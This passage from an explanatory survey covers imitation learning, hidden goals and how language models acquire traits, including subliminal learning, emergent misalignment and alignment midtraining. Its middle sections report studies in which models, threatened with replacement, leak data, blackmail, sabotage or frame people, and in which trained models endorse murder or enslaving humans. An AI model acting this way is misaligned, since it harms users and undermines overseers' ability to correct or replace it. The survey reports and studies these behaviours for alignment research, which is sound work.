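De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by showing some of the networks the teacher's previous action. In the games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. All the networks predicted the teacher's actions almost perfectly on data held back from training. But those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In *Pong*, they predicted the teacher's actions better than the other networks but scored lower.

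The paper also reproduces results from an earlier driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where some learners could see the car's recent positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-back recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Human interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The number of collisions varied a lot between runs, but the learners with more information did worse on every measure of actual driving. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a learner that can work out its last action can do well on the recording by repeating that action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

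The misleading cue can also be an object that happened to be nearby. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands next to the cup. It may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and then fail when someone moves the bowl.

To find the right cues, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could work with any combination of its inputs switched off. With *n* inputs there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, each a different guess about what the teacher was responding to. The system can test these guesses by acting on them and adding up the reward, or by asking the teacher about situations where the guesses disagree most. On the two control tasks, tens of trial runs closed most of the gap. Asking the teacher also helped there, and took far fewer questions than DAgger, but it didn't work on the Atari games.

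Both remedies give the learner more information about the goal, either through the reward or through the teacher's answers. A teacher with a private goal might prefer to point out the right cue without saying why it matters. *GABRIL* (2025) similarly uses recordings of where a person looked to guide the learner's attention during training. But if the firm's teacher keeps looking at the parcel shelf, the gaze recording also reveals something about the goal.

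### When the teacher knows something the learner can't see

The learner may also be unable to see the right cue. Suppose a delivery reaches the depot at 80% of steps, and the teacher gets a text message just before each delivery. The teacher sends the robot to the depot when there is a message and to the office when there isn't. The firm earns 1 at every step when the robot is in the right place, so the teacher's choices earn it 1 at every step.

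In the recording, 80% of trips go to the depot and 20% to the office. A perfect clone reproduces this pattern, but without the messages, its trips are unrelated to the deliveries, so it is in the right place with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A robot that always stayed at the depot would do better, at 0.8. The clone matches the recording and still earns about a third less than the teacher, because the reward depends on something the recording leaves out.

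*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) studies the same problem using the example of drones filming motorway traffic. The footage shows the cars' speeds and positions, but not the tail lights that the drivers react to. In a simplified version, the position *Z* and the tail light *L* are each 0 or 1. The right action is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The driver sees both and always scores 1. A learner that sees only *Z* finds that the driver chose each action half the time, whatever *Z* was. It copies these frequencies exactly and scores 0.5.

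They also work out when copying is safe. Let *X* be the action and *Y* the reward. The learner needs to see a set of facts *Z* that accounts for every connection between *X* and *Y* apart from the effects of the action itself. In the notation of causal diagrams, this is

$$(Y \perp X \mid Z)\ \text{ in the diagram without the arrows leading out of } X$$

If such a set exists, the learner can match the teacher's average score by copying how often the teacher takes each action given *Z*. If no such set exists, knowing which things influence which isn't enough to guarantee a match, though the probabilities in the recordings sometimes make a match possible. The tail light breaks the condition because it affects both what the driver does and which action is best. If the light affected only the driver's choice, a clone could do as well as the driver without seeing it.

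A fixed goal doesn't cause this problem by itself. The lease is the same on every trip, so a clone that doesn't know about it loses nothing while the job stays the same. The text messages, however, change from step to step. The firm can therefore keep the lease private and still signal the robot when a delivery is due.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove what a clone learns when it can't see everything the teacher sees. If *o* is what the learner observes in situation *s*, its policy becomes the average of the teacher's policies over all the situations that look like *o*:

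$$\pi_{\text{learner}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(s)\mid \text{the learner sees } o\right]$$

This average can be a very bad policy. In one example, an agent chooses one of four doors. The first opens with a code and is worth 1. The other three open freely. One of them is worth 2 and the other two are worth −2 each, and the good one changes every time. A teacher who knows which door is good always opens it and earns 2. The clone learns to pick one of the three at random, and loses 0.67 on average. With ten doors, it would lose 1.56. An agent that knew the code but not the good door could earn 1 every time, but the teacher never demonstrates the code.

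*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a robot that copies a person's detour around an obstacle the robot can't see, and then repeats the detour after the obstacle is gone. Demonstrations also don't show how to look for information the teacher already has. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out that a fruit-picking robot may need to explore, but its human teachers never demonstrate this because they don't need to.

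Weihs and colleagues address the problem by having the learner copy the teacher only where it can predict the teacher's actions well. Elsewhere it learns from the reward by trial and error. Their method did better than pure imitation and pure reinforcement learning on a range of simulated tasks, but it requires access to the reward, which a teacher who values privacy wants to withhold.

The learner can also work out the hidden fact from what has happened so far. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) shows that a learner with a memory can eventually match the teacher's average performance if events reveal the hidden fact and the learner can recover from early mistakes. This works for methods that train the learner on its own behaviour, such as DAgger, but methods that use only the teacher's recordings struggle. The drawback of memory is that a clone may copy its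 own last action.

### The same examples with different explanations

Developers of language models face a similar problem. They train a model to predict large amounts of text, then fine-tune it on example conversations in which an assistant behaves well. These examples are demonstrations, and they can't cover everything users will ask for.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading an explanation first changes what a model learns from examples. The examples were chats in which the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. A person might have these preferences because they value affordable things, because they value American things, or just because they like those cheeses.

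The researchers started with two copies of Llama 3.1-8B that had been through only the first stage of training. They trained one on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by support for America. This stage is called midtraining because it comes between the original training and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats. Afterwards, the first copy preferred more affordable options in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed these values less strongly.

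In the second experiment, which tested safety, a model worked as a company's email agent and learned from the emails that the company might replace it. The researchers counted its actions as misaligned if it tried to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The documents explained why an AI system shouldn't protect itself this way. They discussed, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were simple one-question conversations, nothing like the email task.

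Baines, Bostock and colleagues later retested the released models in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). The table gives the share of misaligned responses, with their measurements in brackets.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% (67%) | 54% (51%) |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% (48%) | 14% (14%) |
| Documents, then examples | 5% (3%) | 7% (11%) |

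The documents made a large difference to Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, the examples alone produced most of the improvement, and in the second set of measurements the documents reduced misalignment only from 14% to 11%.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Models that had read the documents did better at every size, and needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach the same result. But with enough examples that included written reasoning, the version of Qwen3 that hadn't read the documents caught up. Both versions then came close to zero misalignment, so the test was too easy to show which was better. Those examples also included explanation, since the written reasoning gave the model reasons for each response.

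A further comparison kept the same five rules and added either explanations of the values behind them or more detailed sub-rules. Both additions reduced misalignment, but the explanations did more to stop the model from reinterpreting its own rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the sub-rules and 2% with the explanations.

### How easily the examples override the explanation

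The cheese result turned out to be less reliable than the agentic one. Baines and colleagues repeated it as closely as they could on six models. If an explanation changes what a model learns from the examples, reading it should have a larger effect on a model that also sees the examples than on one that doesn't. They therefore calculated

$$\bigl(T_{\text{documents, cheese}} - T_{\text{cheese}}\bigr) - \bigl(T_{\text{documents}} - T_{\text{neither}}\bigr)$$

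where *T* is how strongly the model shows the value. Out of twelve tests, six gave a clearly positive result, one was marginal, and five showed no significant effect. The Llama model had the strongest effect for the American explanation and none for affordability. Some of the documents' influence was more direct, because reading about pro-American values made some models more pro-American whether or not they saw the cheese chats. Each result came from a single training run.

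The researchers also built a test in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who assign work by the fixed rules of a charter, regardless of cost. Another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. The researchers then tested them on cases where the charter's choice was not the cheapest.

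| Documents the model read | Follows them after training on ambiguous examples | Follows them if 2% of the examples go the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Choose the cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

When the examples were ambiguous, the models did what their documents had described. But replacing just 164 examples with ones that favoured the other motive reversed that preference, even though the models had trained on 190 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) of documents. When asked about the charter in conversation, the model that had stopped following it still endorsed it about as often as the model that hadn't.

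In another test, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Reading the explanatory documents raised the share of correct choices on the other two from 19% to 53% in the larger model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain shrank when the documents described those two clauses in general terms, without worked cases. These results come mostly from one simple setting, and the researchers expect that AI companies have better methods. Still, the results suggest that an explanation helps most when demonstrations leave a question open, and that even a few conflicting examples can override the explanation.

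Later training can weaken the effect too. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a model about the size of o4-mini trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well in fictional scenarios. Another copy was trained on documents about systems behaving badly. After further training on mathematics and coding, the two differed as expected on questions resembling the documents, but they didn't differ consistently on more realistic tests of conversations and agentic tasks. The documents were stories about particular choices and didn't systematically explain the rules the model was meant to follow, so the experiment didn't directly test the method used by Li and colleagues.

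### Demonstrations that include reasons

A teacher can also put the reasons into the demonstrations themselves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers did this at the AI company Anthropic. They tested the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model in situations where it had a strong goal and could achieve it through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. On average, the model took the unethical option in 22% of cases.

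Researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas much like those used to test a model, and trained it on about 10,000 responses in which it had behaved correctly. Although every example showed the right conduct, the misalignment rate fell only to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the model to think about its ethical obligations, and removed the instructions before training. These responses also showed correct conduct, but explained it more fully in terms of ethics and values.

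| Training data | Size in tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None of the sets below | – | 22% |
| Correct conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Correct conduct with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More data of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The reasoning in these examples is the explanation that a user would see. The researchers had switched off the model's separate private reasoning.

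The advice data produced the more interesting result, because its examples were so different from the tests. In the examples, a user faced a dilemma and the model gave advice, whereas in the tests the model faced the dilemma and had to act. One example is about a power company that wants to let automated defences act without human approval. A model trained on this advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour than models trained on dilemmas like those in the tests.

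In the final step of making this data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%. This supports the idea that the content of the explanation matters, but the rewriting may have improved the responses in other ways. The first dataset also contained some reasons. In one published example, the model refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity. The experiment therefore compares weaker explanations with stronger ones, and doesn't show exactly what a model learns from conduct alone.

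Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Unlike in OpenAI's experiment, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, possibly because this later training rewarded harmless behaviour while OpenAI's included no safety training. The researchers acknowledge that they tested a limited set of scenarios, that they don't fully understand why the methods work, and that other companies may get different results.

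Two other results suggest that models can learn broadly from good conduct. Google DeepMind researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash documents about its intended traits, then example chats that showed those traits. They found that the chats effectively instilled the traits, including in unfamiliar situations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios, which improved its results on dozens of tests beyond the areas it had trained on. But a reward also carries information about the goal, so this second result isn't evidence that a learner can do without that information.

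### Why a less informed teacher can be better

One study seems to suggest the opposite. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid part of the task from the people demonstrating it. The recordings still contained the full view, so the learner could see more than the demonstrators had.

In a maze game, players guided a mouse to a piece of cheese. Some could see the whole maze and took the shortest route, which averaged 29 steps. The "blindfolded" players saw only the area around the mouse, so they had to explore and took 52 steps on average. The researchers trained clones on recordings from 100 mazes and tested them on new ones.

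| Teachers | Recordings | Total steps | Score in new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the whole maze | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| Saw the whole maze | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Blindfolded | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |

The second row shows that having more steps to learn from doesn't fully explain the advantage. Both kinds of clone did well in the training mazes, but the clones of blindfolded players had learned how to search, while those of fully informed players had learned routes through particular mazes.

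The researchers also had people steer a real robot arm to insert pegs into holes of matching shape. For the blindfolded teachers, software covered the hole in the camera image, so they had to feel their way by moving and turning the peg. After training on only a square and a star, a clone of the informed teachers inserted a plus-shaped peg 20% of the time and an ellipse 17%, while a clone of the blindfolded teachers inserted them 100% and 96% of the time. When the researchers added moderate visual noise instead of covering the hole, the clone's success rates were 96% and 79%. With too much noise, the teachers often failed and the clone's rates dropped to 21% and 54%.

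The theory behind this gives an upper limit on how far a clone falls short of the best policy, averaged over new tasks. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, it is

$$RH\left(\mathcal{E}_{\text{teacher}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{training}} + \sqrt{\frac{I\,|A|\log(|A|/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{\log(|\Pi|\,m/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

Here *R* is the highest total reward, *H* the number of steps, |*A*| the number of possible actions and |Π| the number of policies the learner could end up with. The two error terms measure how often the teacher departs from the best action and how often the clone fails to match the recordings. There are *m* demonstrated tasks with *n* recordings each, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

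The important quantity is *I*, which measures how much the teacher's behaviour draws on information about the particular task. Cutting *I* to a quarter halves the square-root term, just as demonstrating four times as many tasks would. A blindfold reduces *I*, but it can also increase the teacher's errors. The blindfold helps if the teacher can still do the job by exploring and taking longer does little harm. The proof assumes a limited list of actions, so it covers the maze but not the continuous movements of the robot arm.

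### Withholding details and withholding reasons

The blindfolded teachers knew the goal, which was to get the mouse to the cheese or the peg into the hole, and lacked only details such as the layout of the maze. Their results therefore don't conflict with the evidence that learners benefit from reasons. They also fit the results on hidden information, where problems arose because teachers knew more than their learners. In the example with four doors, a teacher who knew the code but not which door was good would always enter the code, and a clone of that teacher would earn 1 every time instead of losing 0.67.

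A firm should therefore consider hiding details from the teacher if the job varies from place to place, the teacher can find out what is needed by trying, and mistakes are easy to undo. The learner also needs to remember what has already failed so that it can search well. Explanations are more useful when the demonstrations fit several motives that would lead to different behaviour later, as the cheese preferences did. A learner that will only ever repeat the same job in the same conditions may need neither explanations nor a teacher with details hidden.

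None of these studies tested a teacher who wanted to keep the goal secret. The blindfolds hid details from the teachers to improve the learner, and nobody measured how much an observer could infer from the recordings. Exploring might make the early part of a recording less revealing, but every successful maze run still ended at the cheese. The studies also didn't test whether a teacher could explain part of the job without giving away the rest. For example, the firm could tell the robot to keep the lift clear because wheelchair users need it, without revealing anything about the lease.

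The firm could also invent a reason. In the cheese experiment, the researchers wrote two explanations for the same preferences, and a model could learn from either. But a false reason would also affect what the learner does in new situations. If the firm said it used the depot because it had charging points, a robot that believed this might move to another building with better ones.

Telling a language model the real reason also carries a risk, because the model may repeat the reason without acting on it. Some of the models that Baines and colleagues trained to assign crews quoted the charter word for word in their reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. A firm using such a model would have disclosed its reasons without getting the behaviour they were meant to produce.

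## What language models pick up beyond the task shown

A firm that trains a language model only on examples doesn't give it the reasons for the task, but the model can still learn more than the task from them. Companies routinely train new models on the outputs of older ones, and those outputs can carry traces of the older models' dispositions, even ones unrelated to the task.

### Subliminal learning

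Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. Their main experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student:

1. The researchers gave the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction) telling it that it loved owls and thought about them all the time.
2. They asked it to continue short lists of numbers, and collected 30,000 answers.
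3. A filter removed every answer that broke a strict format of digits, spaces and basic punctuation. From the rest, the researchers kept 10,000 at random.
4. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on these answers, without the instruction about owls.
5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal, using 50 different wordings.

The student named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The researchers found similar shifts for other animals and for trees. Students did not shift in this way if their numbers came from a teacher with no special instruction, or from one that preferred something else.

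Harmful dispositions spread too. The researchers made a teacher misaligned by training GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which causes misbehaviour well beyond coding. They also removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output. In another version, the teacher solved school maths problems, and they kept only correct solutions that showed no sign of bad intent. They then asked the students neutral questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.

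| Student's training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None (the original GPT-4.1) | 0% |
| Numbers from the misaligned teacher | Almost 10% |
| Numbers from well-behaved teachers | Under 1% |
| Maths solutions from the misaligned teacher | About 8% |
| Maths solutions from well-behaved teachers | Under 1% |

Some of the answers recommended murder or endorsed the elimination of humanity, although nothing of the kind appeared in the training data.

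Two results make it unlikely that the filter missed subtle references to owls. When the researchers put the same number lists in the student's prompt instead of training it on them, its preferences didn't change. Students built on a different model from the teacher's also mostly failed to pick up the trait, though they should have been able to learn from any readable reference to owls in the numbers. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed traits to each other and reportedly share the same starting weights.

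### Why copying numbers can change other behaviour

Cloud and colleagues support this with a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. A toy model with two weights, *u* and *v*, shows the idea. Both weights start at 0. The model's liking for owls is *u* + *v*, and the number it writes is *u*. Training the teacher to like owls raises both weights to 0.1, so its liking for owls becomes 0.2 and it writes 0.1. A student that starts from the same zeros and is trained only to write 0.1 has to raise *u* to 0.1, which also raises its liking for owls to 0.1, half the teacher's.

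If a student's weights had different roles, so that its preference for owls was *v* − *u*, the same training would reduce that preference.

For the general case, let Δ<sub>T</sub> be the change in the teacher's weights and Δ<sub>S</sub> the change in the student's. The matrix *J*(*x*) converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in the answer to question *x*. If the student takes one small training step to reduce its squared error, then approximately

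$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T \ \propto\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\bigl\lVert J(x)\,\Delta_T\bigr\rVert^2 \ \ge\ 0$$

The term *J*(*x*)Δ<sub>T</sub> is how much the teacher's training changed its answer to *x*, and the student's step is in the direction that reduces that gap. A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. If the result is above zero, the student also gets better at whatever the teacher trained for, even if the student's own questions were unrelated. The result is zero if the teacher's training didn't change its answers to those questions. In the toy model, this would happen if the number written were *u* − *v*.

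The theorem covers one small training step towards the teacher's full output probabilities, whereas the experiments used many steps on filtered samples. It shows that shared starting weights are enough for some transfer, but leaves open whether transfer can happen without them.

### Steering vectors and low-rank training

Two papers from June 2026 examined the effect in models whose weights are public. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace it to a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes a model towards some behaviour when added to its internal activity. They calculated the teacher's vector by comparing its internal activity *h* under the trait prompt and a neutral one:

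$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[h(\text{trait prompt},x) - h(\text{neutral prompt},x)\bigr]$$

Such a vector makes the model talk about cats, for example, but it also has arbitrary side effects, such as making some numbers slightly more likely. Filtered number lists contain only the side effects. A student model can reproduce those side effects by learning a similar vector, which also gives it the preference for cats.

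When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students hardly picked up the trait, even though the teacher still had its prompt. Using the vector without the prompt did transmit the trait. Undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of the effect, so the vector explains much of the result but not all. The vectors also help predict which traits will spread. Across 16 animals, those whose vectors strongly changed the original model's preferences tended to transfer best, and the four whose vectors had no effect didn't transfer at all.

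Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) emphasize the training method more in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose rank limits how many independent changes it can make. With a teacher model that favored wolves, the student model named wolves 9% of the time before training, and afterward 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. Training all the original weights instead had no effect.

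The effect also depended on the system prompt. The rank-32 student had trained under the default prompt for the Qwen family of models. When tested with an empty prompt, it named wolves only 13% of the time. Applying the add-on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect for the animals tested this way. So a student might seem free of a trait in one setting but show it in another.

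Blank and colleagues likewise found no subliminal learning when they trained all the weights. They concluded that it requires an adaptive optimiser, a training procedure that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. They acknowledged that other researchers produced the effect with a simpler optimiser after tuning its settings, but they couldn't reproduce that result.

### Transfer without shared starting weights

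In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo contradicted several of these claims in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a small language model available in versions with different starting weights and orderings of the training data. They trained thousands of students on number lists and counted how many preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

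| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row contains far more successful students than chance would produce, so transfer doesn't require shared starting weights, though sharing them makes the effect much larger. In the fourth row, the typical gain is less than one percentage point, even when counting only the 19% of students that beat every control. A few students in that row gained much more, up to 61 points. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

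Tang and colleagues also produced the effect while training all of Pythia-160M's weights with a non-adaptive optimiser, which needed a much higher learning rate. The effect therefore doesn't always require LoRA or an adaptive optimiser, although these may make it easier to produce in the larger chat models used in the June papers. If an experiment finds no transfer, its training settings may be the reason.

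This doesn't rule out the steering-vector account, which can be correct even if LoRA isn't essential. But the account's explanation of why traits stay within one model now has to allow for exceptions. The account doesn't conflict with the theorem, since the vector may describe the change the theorem predicts.

Researchers disagree about where in the numbers the signal lies. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers, the effect became much weaker, which suggests that their order matters. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher started its answers with each number. Pythia students kept 40% to 92% of the effect and OLMo students kept 5% to 36%, so different models may carry the signal in different ways.

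The October paper also tested a form of distillation in which the student writes ordinary text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. The teacher's preference for bears spread to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. The student receives more than a recorded demonstration, because the probabilities include how likely the teacher was to write "bear" even where the text never mentions one. When training used only the teacher's ten most likely words at each point, excluding animal names from the training target greatly reduced the effect.

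Models may also pass on traits through ordinary prose. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes using normal-looking text to pass on positive feelings about New York City, Catholicism and Stalin between model families. This may not be the same mechanism as passing on traits through lists of numbers, because prose can carry much more meaning.

All of these teachers were models. A human teacher doesn't share starting weights with the learner, so the theorem gives no reason to expect this kind of transfer from a person's demonstrations.

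### When examples suggest a motive

The number lists look meaningless, but some demonstrations visibly suggest a motive. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests and answers. Each answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original model. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

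Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The 20% figure comes from eight selected questions. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class. With this change, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intent behind the examples as well as their content. Someone who secretly gives a customer unsafe code probably doesn't wish them well, but may just be helping if the customer wants it for a security course. This fits the evidence that explanations change what models learn from the same examples, although here the only explanation was in the user's request.

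Training data without security flaws can also cause misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27% of unrelated prompts after training on medical data, 35% after finance data and 27% after sports data. Betley and colleagues also instructed a model to be evil and had it write lists of numbers, then trained other models on the lists without those instructions. The trained models gave misaligned answers, most often when a question's format resembled the training data. The lists often contained numbers like 666, but Cloud and colleagues' filtered experiment suggests that some of the effect may have been subliminal.

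One explanation is that the model already contains a representation of a malicious character, and the examples activate it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this on a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Blocking a set of directions in the model's internal activity throughout training reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0%. Adding those directions to a model that had never seen the bad examples raised its rate to as much as 45.4%. This is strong evidence that the directions matter in this model, but researchers haven't settled why narrow training has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a misalignment rate can change substantially when researchers use a different judge or threshold to score the same answers.

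If a teacher doesn't give the respectable reason for a task, the learner may therefore infer a bad one. For example, if the firm trains a language model on evasive replies to its landlord without mentioning that it is negotiating a lease, the model might learn to be evasive with everyone. None of these experiments tested ordinary business discretion, so the effect could be much weaker or absent. But the security-course result suggests that even briefly mentioning a harmless reason can make a difference.

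### Whether a model can describe what it learned

In 2025, Jan Betley and others reported that models can sometimes describe a policy they learned only from examples. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on insecure code that can state, "The code I write is insecure".

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the work in the same three settings. They trained one model to prefer gambles to smaller, guaranteed rewards, and another to write insecure code. Other models learned a game called Make Me Say, in which the model has to get a person to say a secret word without saying it first or letting the person guess the aim. The researchers then asked the models about their own behaviour, such as whether they preferred risk or safety, or which of ten words they wanted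 the user to say. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the learned behaviour, with a single range covering two sizes of LoRA add-on.

| What the examples showed | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82–85% |
| Getting a person to say "ring" | 66–72% |
| Getting a person to say "spring" | 56–68% |

Of these examples, the game is most like showing a task without stating its goal. The model saw only conversations that led towards a word, but could often identify the word afterwards.

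These answers don't necessarily show that a model can examine itself. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced the self-descriptions by adding a single steering vector, and the vectors for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated. A vector that makes risk more attractive could make a model answer "risk" without using any knowledge of its past choices. The difference hardly matters to a teacher with a secret, because the answer is correct either way.

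Other experiments have found much less self-knowledge. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), models learned to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. Training raised compliance from 4% to 90%, but the models' scores for listing their constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. This failure was limited to listing the constraints. In another test, the model's reports about itself were more accurate than predictions based on its internal activity.

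*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with what they actually did. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (a score of 0.35) than its own answers did (0.24). Much of what a model reports about itself may therefore be a general belief about AI systems. Someone questioning a trained model could check for this by asking a copy without that training the same questions. If both give the same answer, it probably doesn't reveal anything about the training.

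*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) presents a method for investigators who have access to a model's weights. They attach a small trained add-on that makes the model describe what it learned. The method uses only the trained model and its training data. It detected all seven behaviours that the researchers had implanted, including some that appeared only under narrow conditions. An earlier method missed several and reported wrong behaviours instead. An engineer may therefore be able to identify the policy a model learned even when the model can't answer a direct question about it.

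### Recovering the teacher's prompt

An outsider may not need the learner at all. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, work backwards from the number lists to the teacher's system prompt. If the true prompt is *s*\*, and *s* is a guess, the average error in predicting the teacher's answers is

$$L(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x,s^{*})\ \Vert\ p(\cdot\mid x,s)\bigr)$$

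The divergence is zero when the guessed prompt is the true one. Under mild conditions, two different prompts never produce exactly the same probabilities, so no other guess brings the divergence to zero. The robot's reward was harder to recover because many rewards produced the same behaviour.

Trying every possible prompt would take far too long, so the method, called SALVE, searches for an approximation:

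1. It replaces the system prompt with a list of adjustable numbers and tunes them until the model predicts the teacher's answers well.
2. It asks the same model to put this artificial prompt into words.
3. It builds the text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the answers.

In tests with four animals, SALVE named the right one in 18 of 20 runs. Several standard prompt-search methods never did. Models given the recovered prompts named the animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the original prompts. Cloud and colleagues had found that another model couldn't identify the trait by reading the numbers, so a search can recover a trait from data that passes inspection.

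SALVE also worked on data that contained the preference but hadn't passed it on to students through ordinary training. When Hu and colleagues changed the training method, some of these students acquired it.

The method needs the weights of the model behind the teacher. The main tests used short prompts about a favourite animal, and these prompts strongly affected the answers. Suppose the firm uses a language model to schedule the robot, and the model's system prompt mentions the lease. The contractor might use the schedules to recover an instruction to favour the depot, but would have much more trouble recovering the mention of the lease if it hardly changed the schedules. The firm can remove this risk by leaving the lease out of the prompt.

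### Three kinds of leak

A learner can acquire a trait from its teacher without being able to describe it, and an outsider can recover a trait from the data even if the learner didn't acquire it. The models that avoided certain ingredients mostly couldn't list the constraint they had acquired, while SALVE recovered preferences that students hadn't acquired.

| Outcome | What someone needs to find out | Does it breach the teacher's privacy? |
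|---|---|---|
| The learner acquires the trait | Enough of the learner's behaviour to notice it | Only if the behaviour reveals the trait to someone the teacher is hiding it from |
| The learner can state the trait | A chance to question the learner | Yes, if such a person asks and can trust the answer |
| An outsider can recover the trait | The training data and suitable tools, in some cases including a model's weights | Yes, even if nobody ever uses the learner |

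A learner can pick up a trait its teacher is keeping secret without disclosing it, but the secret can then be easier to find. The robot reveals its preference for the depot only by going there. A language model may reveal a preference it has picked up in conversations unrelated to its task, as the owl student did whenever someone asked about animals. If the teacher is hiding the preference from a contractor whose engineers can test the learner as often as they like, the engineers may well find it.

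A learner that can state what it learned is more dangerous to the teacher, because people can ask it instead of analysing its behaviour. But a false or generic answer can mislead them. Recovering the goal from the data doesn't depend on the learner's honesty or self-knowledge. Outsiders may also be able to use a deployed model's ordinary responses as data, as the experiments on reconstructing training rewards showed.

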